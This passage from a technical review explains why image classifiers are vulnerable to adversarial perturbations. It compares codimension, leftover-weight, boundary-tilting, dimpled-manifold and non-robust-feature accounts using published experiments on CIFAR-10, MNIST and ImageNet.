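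The model of adversarial training behind this theorem leaves out how networks generalise. It guarantees correct labels inside the balls and allows any label outside them. A real network computes a continuous function, and its correct region usually extends past the training balls. For the two sheets, a linear classifier could label both tubes correctly after seeing a handful of samples. The theorem shows that being correct in the balls isn't enough, but it doesn't show that adversarial training needs exponentially more data. It also doesn't make nearest neighbour a practical remedy for photographs, since that method too needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with k.

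### Experiments with circles and planes

To test the effect of codimension, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built artificial datasets whose shape stays the same while D grows. One dataset is two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3, with 1,000 training points on each. Two coordinates describe the circles and all the others are zero. Networks with ordinary training became steadily less robust as the number of zero coordinates increased.

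They also measured the angle between the normal space and each perturbation from a one-step gradient attack. Almost all the angles were small, which they take as evidence that attacks leave the manifold. It helps to compare their figures with the share of random directions that would fall equally close to the normal space:

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° |
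|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

In low codimension, the attacks clearly favour normal directions. In codimension 500, the small angles between the attacks and the normal space are no evidence of a preference, because a random direction would be even closer to that space. Normal directions also differ from one another, since one of them points straight from one circle towards the other, and moving a point that way makes it look more like the other class.

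The second dataset consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used adversarial training with ε = 1, but attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded, and smaller attacks sufficed as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 samples to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 samples, which made no errors. The test was demanding because ε equalled r, so the tubes touched and the only fully correct boundary was the plane midway between the squares.

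The comparison was less clear on MNIST. With perturbations limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.5, attacks designed for an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to zero, while nearest neighbour still classified 78% of the same images correctly. Attacks designed for nearest neighbour caused errors in nearest neighbour but not in the network.

### Random weights that training never changes

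In the circles experiment, every training point has zeros in the extra coordinates. The network learns nothing about those coordinates, but that alone doesn't explain why it responds to them. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, trace the response to the random weights with which training begins. They make these assumptions:

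- The data lie exactly in a linear subspace with codimension ℓ. Within it, they can have any arrangement.
- The network is N(x) = Σ u_i max(0, w_i·x), with m hidden units and no bias terms. The function max(0, ·) is known as a ReLU, and a unit is active when its input is positive. The sign of N(x) gives the class.
- Each coordinate of the first-layer weights w_i starts as a random number with variance 1/D. The second-layer weights u_i are 1/√m or −1/√m at random.
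- Ordinary or stochastic gradient descent minimises the logistic loss, a standard loss for two classes, by changing only the first-layer weights.

Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to w_i. All the inputs lie in the subspace, so the sum does too, and w_i moves only within the subspace. The part of w_i normal to the subspace, ŵ_i, stays at its random starting value. It doesn't affect the unit's input on the data, because ŵ_i·x = 0 for every x in the subspace. But if an attacker adds a normal perturbation z, the unit's input changes by ŵ_i·z.

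It is easy to estimate the resulting gradient. At a data point where a units are active, the normal part of the input gradient is the sum of u_i ŵ_i over those units. Each ŵ_i has a squared length of about ℓ/D and u_i² = 1/m. Independent random vectors are almost perpendicular in high dimensions, so their squared lengths add up to about aℓ/(mD). Melamed and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the length of the normal part is at least

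√(aℓ / (2mD)).

If half the units are active, D = 3,072 and ℓ = 3,042, this is about 0.5. If the network's output is 1 and keeps falling at that rate, it reaches zero after a step of length 2. That step is small relative to an input with coordinates of size 1, which has length about 55.

A large gradient does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because units can switch on or off along the way. For a point with positive output, Melamed and colleagues therefore construct a perturbation that adds the normal parts ŵ_i of all units with negative second-layer weights and subtracts those of the others. This raises the input to every unit that lowers the output, and reduces the input to every unit that raises it. A point with negative output needs the opposite perturbation. The same direction, up to sign, works for every point in the data subspace, and only the length needed varies. It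 is at most

8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a′) · √(D/ℓ),

where a′ is the number of active units that push the output towards the other class.

The theorem guarantees this only if ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²D), which ensures that the random vectors are close enough to perpendicular. At D = 3,072, this allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a technical limitation of their proof, and the gradient result holds without it. The constant is also large, so if the output is 1 and a quarter of the units count towards a′, the bound is about 45, almost the length of the input. The guaranteed perturbation becomes small relative to the input only in much higher dimensions, since the length of the input grows like √D while the outputs for the points nearest the boundary grow at most like log²D.

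### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

Making the starting weights smaller should help if leftover random weights are the problem. Melamed and colleagues prove that if the starting weights have standard deviation β, the normal part of the gradient is at most β√(2aℓ/m). Reducing β from the usual 1/√D to 1/(D√2) brings this limit below 1/√D, which is 0.018 at D = 3,072. A perturbation then has to be about as long as the input to change the output by 1.

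L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, has a similar effect. With learning rate η and penalty strength λ, each step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ, because nothing else acts on them. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, it takes about 87,000 steps to reach the same limit of 0.018, or roughly 220 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 images.

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights in a three-layer network, using datasets including MNIST projected onto its 32 directions of greatest variance. The smaller the first layer's starting weights, the larger the perturbation an attacker needed, whether the attack was unrestricted or confined to directions outside the data subspace. Attacks within the subspace became hardly any more difficult. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a fully connected network whose data lie in a linear subspace.

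### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, doubt that leftover weights are the main cause. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the learned weights keep growing while the leftover weights stay the same. If training went on forever, the leftover weights' share of the total would shrink toward zero. Haldar and colleagues accept that leftover weights still matter in practice, because training stops after finitely many steps.

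In their own model, the weakness persists even when training converges. The data form several labeled clusters. Each point has a k-dimensional signal, which an isometric (distance-preserving) map places in the D-dimensional space. Each cluster then receives its own random shift, with variance τ² per coordinate, and each point receives a little noise. The network again has two layers with ReLU units, but it has bias terms and both layers are trained. At convergence, each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training points, so it contains a weighted sum of the cluster shifts.

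The attack uses the normal parts of the shifts, adding those of one class and subtracting those of the other. These directions therefore contain a real but faint clue to the label, unlike the normal directions in the model of Melamed and colleagues, which contain no information at all. Let g = D − k be the codimension, q the number of clusters and c the smaller class's share of them. Apart from constants, Haldar and colleagues prove that these perturbation sizes are enough to fool the network with high probability:

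- In the L2 norm, k / (c√(q g τ²)).
- In the L-infinity norm, k√(2 log 2g) / (c g τ).

Under the assumptions, τ² is at most about k/D. If it equals k/D, the L2 size is √(k/q)/c times √(D/g). As D grows, √(D/g) falls towards 1, so the L2 size levels off. The L-infinity size keeps falling towards zero because the same total length spreads over more coordinates.

By this formula, increasing the codimension further would barely change L2 robustness for data the size of CIFAR-10. With 30 intrinsic dimensions (k = 30), √(D/g) is 1.005, and even with 1,000 it would be only 1.22. The bound of Melamed and colleagues contains the same factor, so it also hardly changes once most directions are normal to the data manifold.

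The experimental results are largely consistent with this. In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, the L2 size needed for off-manifold attacks fell as the ambient dimension D grew, then levelled off. Shrinking the initial weights a hundredfold or applying strong weight decay made the networks only slightly more robust, which supports the view that weights left over from initialization aren't the only cause of the weakness.

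Haldar and colleagues then added a uniform grey border to MNIST images. Enlarging the images from 28 by 28 to 34 by 34 pixels, for example, raises D from 784 to 1,156 without changing the distance between any two images. Convolutional networks trained on the larger images were easier to fool, though for L2 attacks the effect again levelled off as the border grew. Networks trained on Fashion-MNIST images with a border were also less robust to L-infinity attacks.

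They also trained networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three resolutions. The two-neighbour estimate of intrinsic dimension hardly changed, rising from 28.9 at 64 by 64 pixels to 31.3 at 320 by 320, while D increased 25-fold. All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolutions were less robust. The test used only L-infinity attacks, and the same L-infinity limit allows changes five times as large in the L2 norm at the highest resolution as at the lowest, though the distances between images also grow about fivefold.

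A robust classifier is still possible in both experiments despite the extra dimensions. A classifier that cropped away the grey border and then applied the original network would be as robust as before. At high resolution, a classifier could average each block of 25 pixels into one and then apply a network trained on small images. Averaging would keep any L-infinity perturbation within its original limit, so the network would lose no robustness. The drop in robustness therefore comes from what the networks learned, or failed to learn, about the extra dimensions.

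### Directions with little variance

Real images do not lie exactly in a small linear subspace. To support their assumption, Melamed and colleagues report that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance of CIFAR-10 and 216 account for 95%. However, the theorem requires zero variance in all the remaining directions. Even slight camera noise would make 50,000 images span all 3,072 dimensions. A curved manifold can also span every dimension without any noise. For example, the winding curve of Stanczuk and colleagues spans all 100 dimensions of its space, so the theorem does not apply to it.

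Removing the low-variance directions does not make classifiers robust, although it would be expected to if those directions were the whole problem. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing et al., 2024) cites two earlier studies in which this kind of dimension reduction failed to improve robustness. It proposes an explanation that also covers data with a little variance in every direction. The paper calls high-variance directions on-manifold and low-variance directions off-manifold.

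Haldar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and distinguishes most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the network must also use the presence of a beak, which varies much less. Gradient descent learns slowly from such a feature because the step size has to be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, here wing length, and the loss is much flatter in the direction of the beak. For logistic regression and two-layer networks without ReLUs, they prove that the number of steps needed grows with the ratio of the two variances. If one feature has a tenth of the standard deviation of another, its weights take about 100 times as many steps to converge.

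Melamed and colleagues study the extreme case, where the data has zero variance in directions off the manifold and the weights in those directions never change. The newer account also predicts when slow learning does no harm. For example, if wing length separated the classes completely, the network could be robust without using the beak.

The experimental support for the slow-learning explanation is weak. If slow learning is the cause, much longer training should help. Haldar and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without adversarial examples and reported about 60% robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 8/255. That would be well above the RobustBench score of early adversarial training. But they tested the network only with projected gradient descent, and its training loss was nearly zero. When a network is this confident, the loss gradient can become too small for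 this attack to use, even if the decision boundary is close. The network needs testing with AutoAttack before anyone can treat the gain as real. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, showed no gain.

### Deeper networks, convolutions and curved data

Part of the argument about leftover weights extends to deeper networks. In a fully connected network of any depth, the gradient for each first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. If those inputs lie in a linear subspace, gradient updates do not change the components of the weight vectors orthogonal to that subspace. The theorem does not show how the later layers, which are also trained, amplify or suppress the effect of these unchanged components.

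Convolutional networks are different because their first-layer filters are small and are applied at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, and its gradient is a weighted sum of small image patches. If these patches span all 27 dimensions, gradient descent can change every part of the filter, even when whole images lie in a small subspace. Random initial weights could still survive in later, fully connected layers. In the MNIST experiment, for instance, the convolutional layers turned most of the grey border into features that were the same for every image, so changing most of the next layer's random weights on those features would have done little to reduce the training loss.

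The optimiser matters too. Adam, one of the most common, rescales the gradient separately for each coordinate, so its steps may lie outside the data subspace unless that subspace lines up with the coordinate axes, as it does in the circles experiment.

Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a small perturbation perpendicular to the tangent space changes the label for curved data. If the data lie on a linear subspace, the normal directions are the same everywhere, so no data point changes the weights in those directions. But on a curved manifold, a direction that is normal at one image can be tangent at another, and the second image provides information about it. How much this helps presumably depends on the curvature and on how many images lie in between.

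*A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) allows curved manifolds. It assigns each point on the manifold the size of the smallest permitted change that reaches the decision boundary. Huang then studies how the vulnerable share of the data grows as larger changes are allowed. The theory takes the classifier as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces a boundary so close to the data.

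### Measurements on trained image classifiers

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary in real networks. Starting from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the smallest change that altered the predicted class, then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The distance to the boundary rose most over the first few directions and slowly after that. In an ordinarily trained network, even the change in the fiftieth direction was hard to see.

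Paiton and colleagues also found that the boundary was close in most of the random mixtures of these directions that they could measure. They could measure only mixtures that reached the boundary within the valid range of pixel values, which were at least 40% of those sampled. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points.

These measurements limit how closely the 50 perpendicular directions can follow the data manifold, although they do not separate tangent from normal directions. If the manifold has 30 dimensions, its tangent space can contain at most 30 perpendicular directions, so on average at least 40% of the squared length of the 50 directions must be normal to the manifold. In that case, real networks are weak in directions that lead off the manifold, as the codimension argument predicts. If the manifold has 50 or more dimensions, all 50 directions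 could be tangent to it, and the measurements set no limit.

Codimension also can't explain why some networks are more robust than others. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the ambient dimension is fixed and the data dimension is low whichever model one trains, so on CIFAR-10 the codimension is the same for a standard network and for the best adversarially trained one. They also argue that codimension can't fully explain adversarial examples, because these also exist on the manifold.

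## Two models of the decision boundary near the data

Accuracy depends only on where the decision boundary crosses the data manifold, so a classifier can separate two classes perfectly while its boundary runs very close to both. Researchers have proposed two models of how this happens. In boundary tilting, a flat boundary tilts until it lies almost along the data. In the dimpled manifold model, a curved boundary follows the data manifold and bends slightly around each training image.

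### Boundary tilting

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and all the data lie on the line x₂ = 0. One class has its mean at x₁ = 1 and lies entirely in x₁ > 0, and the other has its mean at x₁ = −1 and lies entirely in x₁ < 0. A linear classifier with weights (1, 0) computes the score x₁, and its boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, which is 1 unit from each mean.

Now change the weights to (1, 10). The score becomes x₁ + 10x₂, which still equals x₁ on the data, so every point stays correctly classified. The distance from a point to a linear boundary is the size of its score divided by the length of the weight vector. For each mean, this distance falls from 1 to

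1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.0995.

The shortest path from (1, 0) to the boundary is a step of about (−0.01, −0.1), almost perpendicular to the line containing the data. An attacker confined to that line would have to move a distance of 1.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proved this for linear classifiers in general. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, tilting the boundary along it by any angle short of a right angle changes no labels. If the data vary slightly, a few labels change. For normally distributed data centred on the boundary, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, moving from weights (1, 0) to (1, 10) relabels a share of

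arctan(10σ₂/σ₁) / π.

This is 0.3% if σ₂ is a thousandth of σ₁, but 25% if σ₂ is a tenth of σ₁. A steep tilt therefore has little effect on accuracy only in directions of very low variance.

To measure the tilt, Tanay and Griffin reflect one class mean, i, through the boundary to get its mirror image m. They compare m with the other class mean, j, and define the adversarial strength as

s = arctan( ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ ).

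If the reflection lands on the other mean, s is 0. As the boundary approaches i, the reflection moves the point less and s approaches 90°. When the boundary passes midway between the means, s is the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the means. In the example, reflecting (1, 0) gives (0.98, −0.20), which is 0.199 from (1, 0) and 1.99 from the other mean, so the strength is arctan 10, or about 84°.

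High dimension alone does not tilt the decision boundary. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the ambient dimension by 51. A linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s was no easier to fool on the larger images. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it grew from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the norm of the images.

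### Regularisation and overfitting

Tanay and Griffin attribute strong tilts to overfitting, in which a classifier fits accidental patterns in its training set. Their experiments use linear support vector machines, which place the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. Regularisation lets such a classifier misclassify some training points in exchange for a wider gap.

Tanay and Griffin built an artificial task in which the left half of each image was noise, and the right half was black for one class and white for the other. The classifier learned to use only the right half, and an attacker had to repaint that half visibly to change the label. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A regularised classifier stayed within 3° of the line between the class means. Without regularisation, the classifier tilted 87° to fit every noise image, and barely visible changes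 could fool it.

Distinguishing 3s from 7s gave a similar result. The angle rose from 4° with the strongest regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest in between. At the weakest settings, the classifier fitted almost all its training digits but did worse on new ones. Its weights had moved into directions where the digits vary little. They never moved into directions with no variance, because tilting the boundary that way doesn't help to fit any training point. Neural networks, however, can keep weights in those directions from their random initialisation.

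Regularisation prevented the tilt only when the classifier was trained on raw pixels. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, the best classifier had a test error of 1.2% and an angle of 86°. When they instead rescaled all the principal axes, the error was 1.5%, the angle was indistinguishable from 90° and a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ altered the label. Both classifiers were slightly more accurate than those trained on raw pixels, so a strong tilt is not always a sign of overfitting.

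Tanay and Griffin suggested that a non-linear form of tilting, also due to overfitting, causes adversarial examples in deep networks. They did not test this on a deep network.

### The dimpled manifold model

If the data manifold is pictured as a flat sheet halfway up a cube, with clusters of two classes spread over it, one possible decision boundary is an upright wall that winds between the clusters. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021, revised 2022) argues that training instead produces a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, passing just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other.

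They divide training into two phases:

1. **Clinging.** Within a few epochs, or passes through the training data, the boundary moves towards the data manifold until the two almost coincide.
2. **Dimpling.** Over many more epochs, the boundary develops shallow dimples that put each training image on its correct side.

The model also predicts that the gradient of the score is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

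A simple formula describes such a boundary. Let x be a position on the sheet and z the height above it, and suppose the score is h(x) + cz. The boundary is then at height

z = −h(x)/c.

On the sheet, z is zero, so the labels of real inputs depend only on h. The constant c is the gradient in the normal direction. If h is between −1 and 1 and c is 10, the boundary is always within 0.1 of the sheet. Setting h(x) = x₁ and c = 10 gives the tilted boundary of the earlier example, so tilting is the special case in which h is linear.

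Shamir and colleagues use this model to explain several features of adversarial examples. The attacker moves perpendicular to the manifold to reach a nearby boundary, so the result need not resemble any image of the other class. The distance to the boundary is similar for most images because the boundary runs roughly parallel to the manifold. Adversarial training must push the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends in the boundary and can reduce accuracy on clean images.

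They also argue that a perpendicular change looks like noise because it spreads over many pixels in small random amounts. An appendix to the same paper gives a different reason. L-infinity attacks change every pixel by about the same amount, including the background, whereas L2 attacks concentrate on the object and its edges. The noisy look therefore depends at least partly on the norm.

Shamir and colleagues argue that training produces such a boundary because a large normal gradient makes learning easier, since shallow dimples are enough for the boundary to pass under one cluster and over the next. This argument is incomplete for a flat sheet, because the dimpled boundary still has to cross the sheet between the clusters, along the curve h(x) = 0, which is just as complicated as the curve where an upright wall would meet the sheet. Increasing c makes the dimples shallower but leaves the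 curve unchanged. Extra dimensions can help if the manifold is curved, since even a flat boundary can cut a curved sheet along a complicated curve. For flat data, the theorem on untrained weights provides a simpler explanation for the large gradient.

### Watching the boundary during training

To observe the two phases directly, Shamir and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 4,000 hidden units on points along a line in a square, and then on points on a flat sheet in a cube. In both cases, the boundary first moved to the data and then bent around individual points. After 200 epochs, the gradients at the training points were almost perpendicular to the data.

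The set-up makes this outcome likely. The output weights were fixed at random values of 1 or −1, which is large for so many units. If the first-layer weights for three inputs started with a standard deviation of ⅓, a common default, and half the units were active, the normal gradient would typically be about √2,000 / 3 ≈ 15 before training. The boundary could then cling to the sheet without the network learning anything in the normal direction. While the network cannot yet separate the classes, training pulls its scores on the sheet towards zero. The distance to the boundary is roughly the score divided by the gradient, so it shrinks too.

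Nobody can plot the boundary of a large image classifier, so for CIFAR-10 Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50. It started small, fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. This fits the two phases, but it would also fit any process in which the gradient grows early relative to the scores. The average distance doesn't show the direction of the boundary or whether it has dimples.

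Measurements by Paiton and colleagues suggest that the real boundary has a more complicated shape than a sheet in a cube. Shamir and colleagues expect the boundaries between different pairs of classes to have roughly perpendicular "up" directions. With ten classes, nine such boundaries surround each image. If they were locally flat, an attacker would have at most nine mutually perpendicular short routes out of the class. Paiton and colleagues found short routes in as many as 50 perpendicular directions, so the boundary must curve around the image.

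### Attacks on and off an autoencoder's manifold

Testing whether attacks on real images are perpendicular to the data manifold requires an estimate of the manifold's tangent space. Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. They changed each number slightly, recorded how the rebuilt image changed, and took the span of these changes as the tangent space. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder covered only planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only goldfish and white sharks.

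Shamir and colleagues then split ordinary L2 attacks into tangent and normal parts. In a separate test, they confined every attack step to either the tangent space or the normal space and measured how far the attack had to move the input.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the autoencoder's manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of the attack divided by length of its tangent part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
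| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Share of the change in score due to the tangent part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Mean size of unrestricted attacks | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Mean size of tangent attacks | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Mean size of normal attacks | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |

Confining the attack to the normal space makes it at most 4% longer, while confining it to the tangent space makes it about four to six times as long. The networks are clearly sensitive to the directions that lead off the autoencoder's manifold.

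However, the attacks were more perpendicular to the tangent space than a random direction only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they were much less so, which Shamir and colleagues tentatively attribute to the digits being easy to separate with a linear classifier.

The two tests are also not independent. Where the score is nearly linear, the best attack follows the gradient, so the ratio in the second row determines how much longer a tangent attack must be. The predicted factors are 3.7, 5.6 and 5.5, and the measured factors are 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7. Confining attacks to a random subspace of the same dimension as the tangent space would lengthen them by factors of about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. Normal attacks can therefore be shorter mainly because there are so many normal directions, not because each one is unusually sensitive. This supports the general argument from codimension but is weak evidence for dimples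 in particular.

The results also depend on the quality of the autoencoder. The average L2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 2.1 for MNIST, 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.8 for ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this is about 26 and 260 times the size of a typical attack. If the paper's mean squared errors are averages per pixel value, the distances would be much smaller, about 0.15, 0.55 and 3.9, but the last two would still be larger than a typical attack. At such distances, the tangent space at the reconstruction may differ considerably from the one at the original image.

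Errors in the tangent space could bias the result either way. If the autoencoder uses more dimensions than the data manifold has, which Shamir and colleagues think is possible, some normal directions count as tangent. If it blurs fine texture, changes to that texture count as normal directions even though real images vary in texture.

### Training on adversarial images with wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, ran an experiment that any account of adversarial examples has to explain:

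1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
3. Label the altered image with the target class. To a person, a picture of a bird might now carry the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on these images and labels alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

In one version they chose the target class at random. In the other the target was always the next class, so every altered bird was labeled "cat", for instance. The perturbations were limited to an L2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

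| Training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Chance would give 10% and about 11%. The fixed rule makes the result especially surprising, because a network that learned to call everything that looks like a bird a "cat" would fit the training labels perfectly and misclassify nearly every clean bird.

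### The explanation by non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the perturbations contain real information about the target class. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

average of y·f(x) > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation of each input:

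average of [ min over δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. It helps classify real images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change. On this view, the second network learns each class's non-robust features from the perturbations, and these features then help it classify clean images.

A variation on the earlier example shows how this differs from a useless tilt. Let the class means be (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), with independent normal variation of standard deviation 1 in x₁ and 0.1 in x₂. The two coordinates are now equally informative, and either alone gives 84% accuracy. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance. This gives the same weights as before, (1, 10), and an accuracy of 92%. The tilt had no effect on accuracy when x₂ was always zero, but here it improves it. However, an attacker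 needs to shift x₂ by only 0.2 to reverse its relation to the label.

If someone repeated the wrong-label experiment on this data with random targets, x₂ would help predict the new labels, but x₁ would be almost useless. A second classifier would therefore rely on x₂ and reach about 84% accuracy on clean data. In the original example, all clean points have x₂ = 0, so a classifier that relied on x₂ alone could not distinguish them.

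Ilyas and colleagues use their result to argue against the view that overfitting causes boundary tilting. If perturbations only reflected quirks of one training set, a network trained on them should not do well on new images. This objection does not rule out a tilted boundary, which can also arise because a low-variance direction is informative.

A second experiment suggests that the training data contribute to the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and built a new training image for each CIFAR-10 image x. They started from an unrelated image and changed it until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to x. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 21.9% under L2 attacks of size 0.5. Networks trained the same way on the original images, or on images built using a standard network, scored 0% under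 the same attacks.

### The explanation by dimples

Shamir and colleagues explain the wrong-label result without assuming that the perturbations are informative. With height measured from the data manifold, the first network's boundary between "cat" and everything else passes a distance ε below clean cats and ε above clean birds.

- Turning a bird into a "cat" raises it to height 2ε.
- Turning a cat into a "deer" lowers it to −2ε.
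- If the second network also places its boundary ε from each training image, the boundary passes ε below the raised birds, at height ε, and ε above the lowered cats, at height −ε.

These are the same heights as before, so clean cats and birds, at height zero, get their correct labels.

The dimpled account is weak where it assumes that the second boundary stays so close to the altered images. A boundary at height −5ε, beneath the raised birds, would also fit their new label, but it would classify clean birds as "cats". The second network also does not have to use height at all. In the original example with weights (1, 10), reflecting every point through the boundary swaps the two classes. The class mean at (1, 0) moves to (0.98, −0.20) and gets the other class's label. A classifier can now fit all the labels by reversing the sign of x₁, which offers a much wider gap than x₂, but it will misclassify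 every clean point. The dimpled account therefore has to include a reason why the second network would separate the classes along the normal direction, such as a large normal gradient from the start.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Shamir and colleagues regard the two explanations as complementary. They associate non-robust features with off-manifold directions and the features people notice with on-manifold ones. This pairing is problematic for a flat manifold, because a useful feature has to vary between real images, and a coordinate normal to a flat manifold is the same for all of them and cannot predict anything. The pairing works better for curved manifolds, or for data with small, informative variation around the manifold. The two explanations therefore differ on whether clean images contain information about their class in the directions that attacks use.

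One way to test this would be to add coordinates that are zero in every clean image and repeat the wrong-label experiment with perturbations confined to them. If the second network still classified clean images well, useful non-robust features could not explain its accuracy, because the added coordinates contain no information about the labels.

The evidence is mixed. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested that the attacks also add faint traces of robust features, and attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version to these traces. They are less likely to explain the result in the fixed-rule version, where the much stronger robust features of the original image all point to the wrong class.

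In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also generalised to the original test set. Wallace treats the wrong-label experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. If wrong labels on unaltered images can pass on what a model has learned, good accuracy on clean images does not by itself prove that the perturbations contain useful features. That accuracy fits the dimpled account at least as well, because in that account the second network also recovers the first network's boundary.

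*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. Ilyas and colleagues report that a network trained on these examples does not become a good classifier. This result is harder to fit into the dimpled account, in which any perturbation that crosses the first network's boundary should be suitable training material. The non-robust account predicts the failure, because these perturbations depend on quirks of one network instead of features of the data. The examples also show that non-robust features cannot account for every adversarial example, which Ilyas and colleagues accept.

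The two accounts also predict different effects of adversarial training. If non-robust features cause adversarial examples, this training makes a network rely on different features. Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial training to produce a similar boundary with deeper dimples. Comparing the features that ordinary and adversarially trained networks use on clean images would help distinguish the accounts.

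Neither account is generally accepted. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is still no consensus on the mechanism and propose superposition as another explanation. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features whose overlaps with a target feature add up. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the wrong-label experiment works because perturbations contain interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on real images.

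In small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition generally went with less robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They had only indirect evidence for ResNet18 and could not change superposition in a real image classifier to see whether the classifier's robustness changed.

### Transfer between models

Adversarial examples built for one network often fool others. Shamir and colleagues list this as the main open problem for their model and hope that the shared shape of the data manifold will help explain it.

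A shared manifold is not enough to explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. A sheet in a cube has only one normal line, so two networks can differ only in which side they assign to each class. With 3,042 normal dimensions, the networks can have entirely different normal gradients. If these came from independent random starting weights, the cosine of the angle between them would typically be about 1/√3,042, or 0.018. A perturbation along one network's normal gradient would then change the other network's score only about 2% as much as an equal-sized perturbation along that other network's own gradient. Frequent transfer therefore suggests that training on similar data gives networks similar sensitivities.

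Non-robust features would be such a common cause, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same ones. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-rule images built with a ResNet-50. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of each architecture. Architectures that learned more from the wrongly labelled images were also easier to fool. This is what we would expect if the networks share non-robust features, although five architectures are a small sample.

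*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that robust classifiers are a better source of transferable adversarial examples than standard classifiers. It proposes that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger patterns that people recognise. If so, an attack on the small patterns would also involve the visible content of the image, and dividing features into robust on-manifold and non-robust off-manifold ones would be too simple.

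## Adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold

A classifier can make mistakes on the data manifold, where inputs could have come from the data distribution, and an attacker can search for these mistakes. Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model instead place adversarial examples just off the manifold. Researchers disagree about how common on-manifold mistakes are and how closely they are related to ordinary adversarial examples.

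### Defining an on-manifold adversarial example

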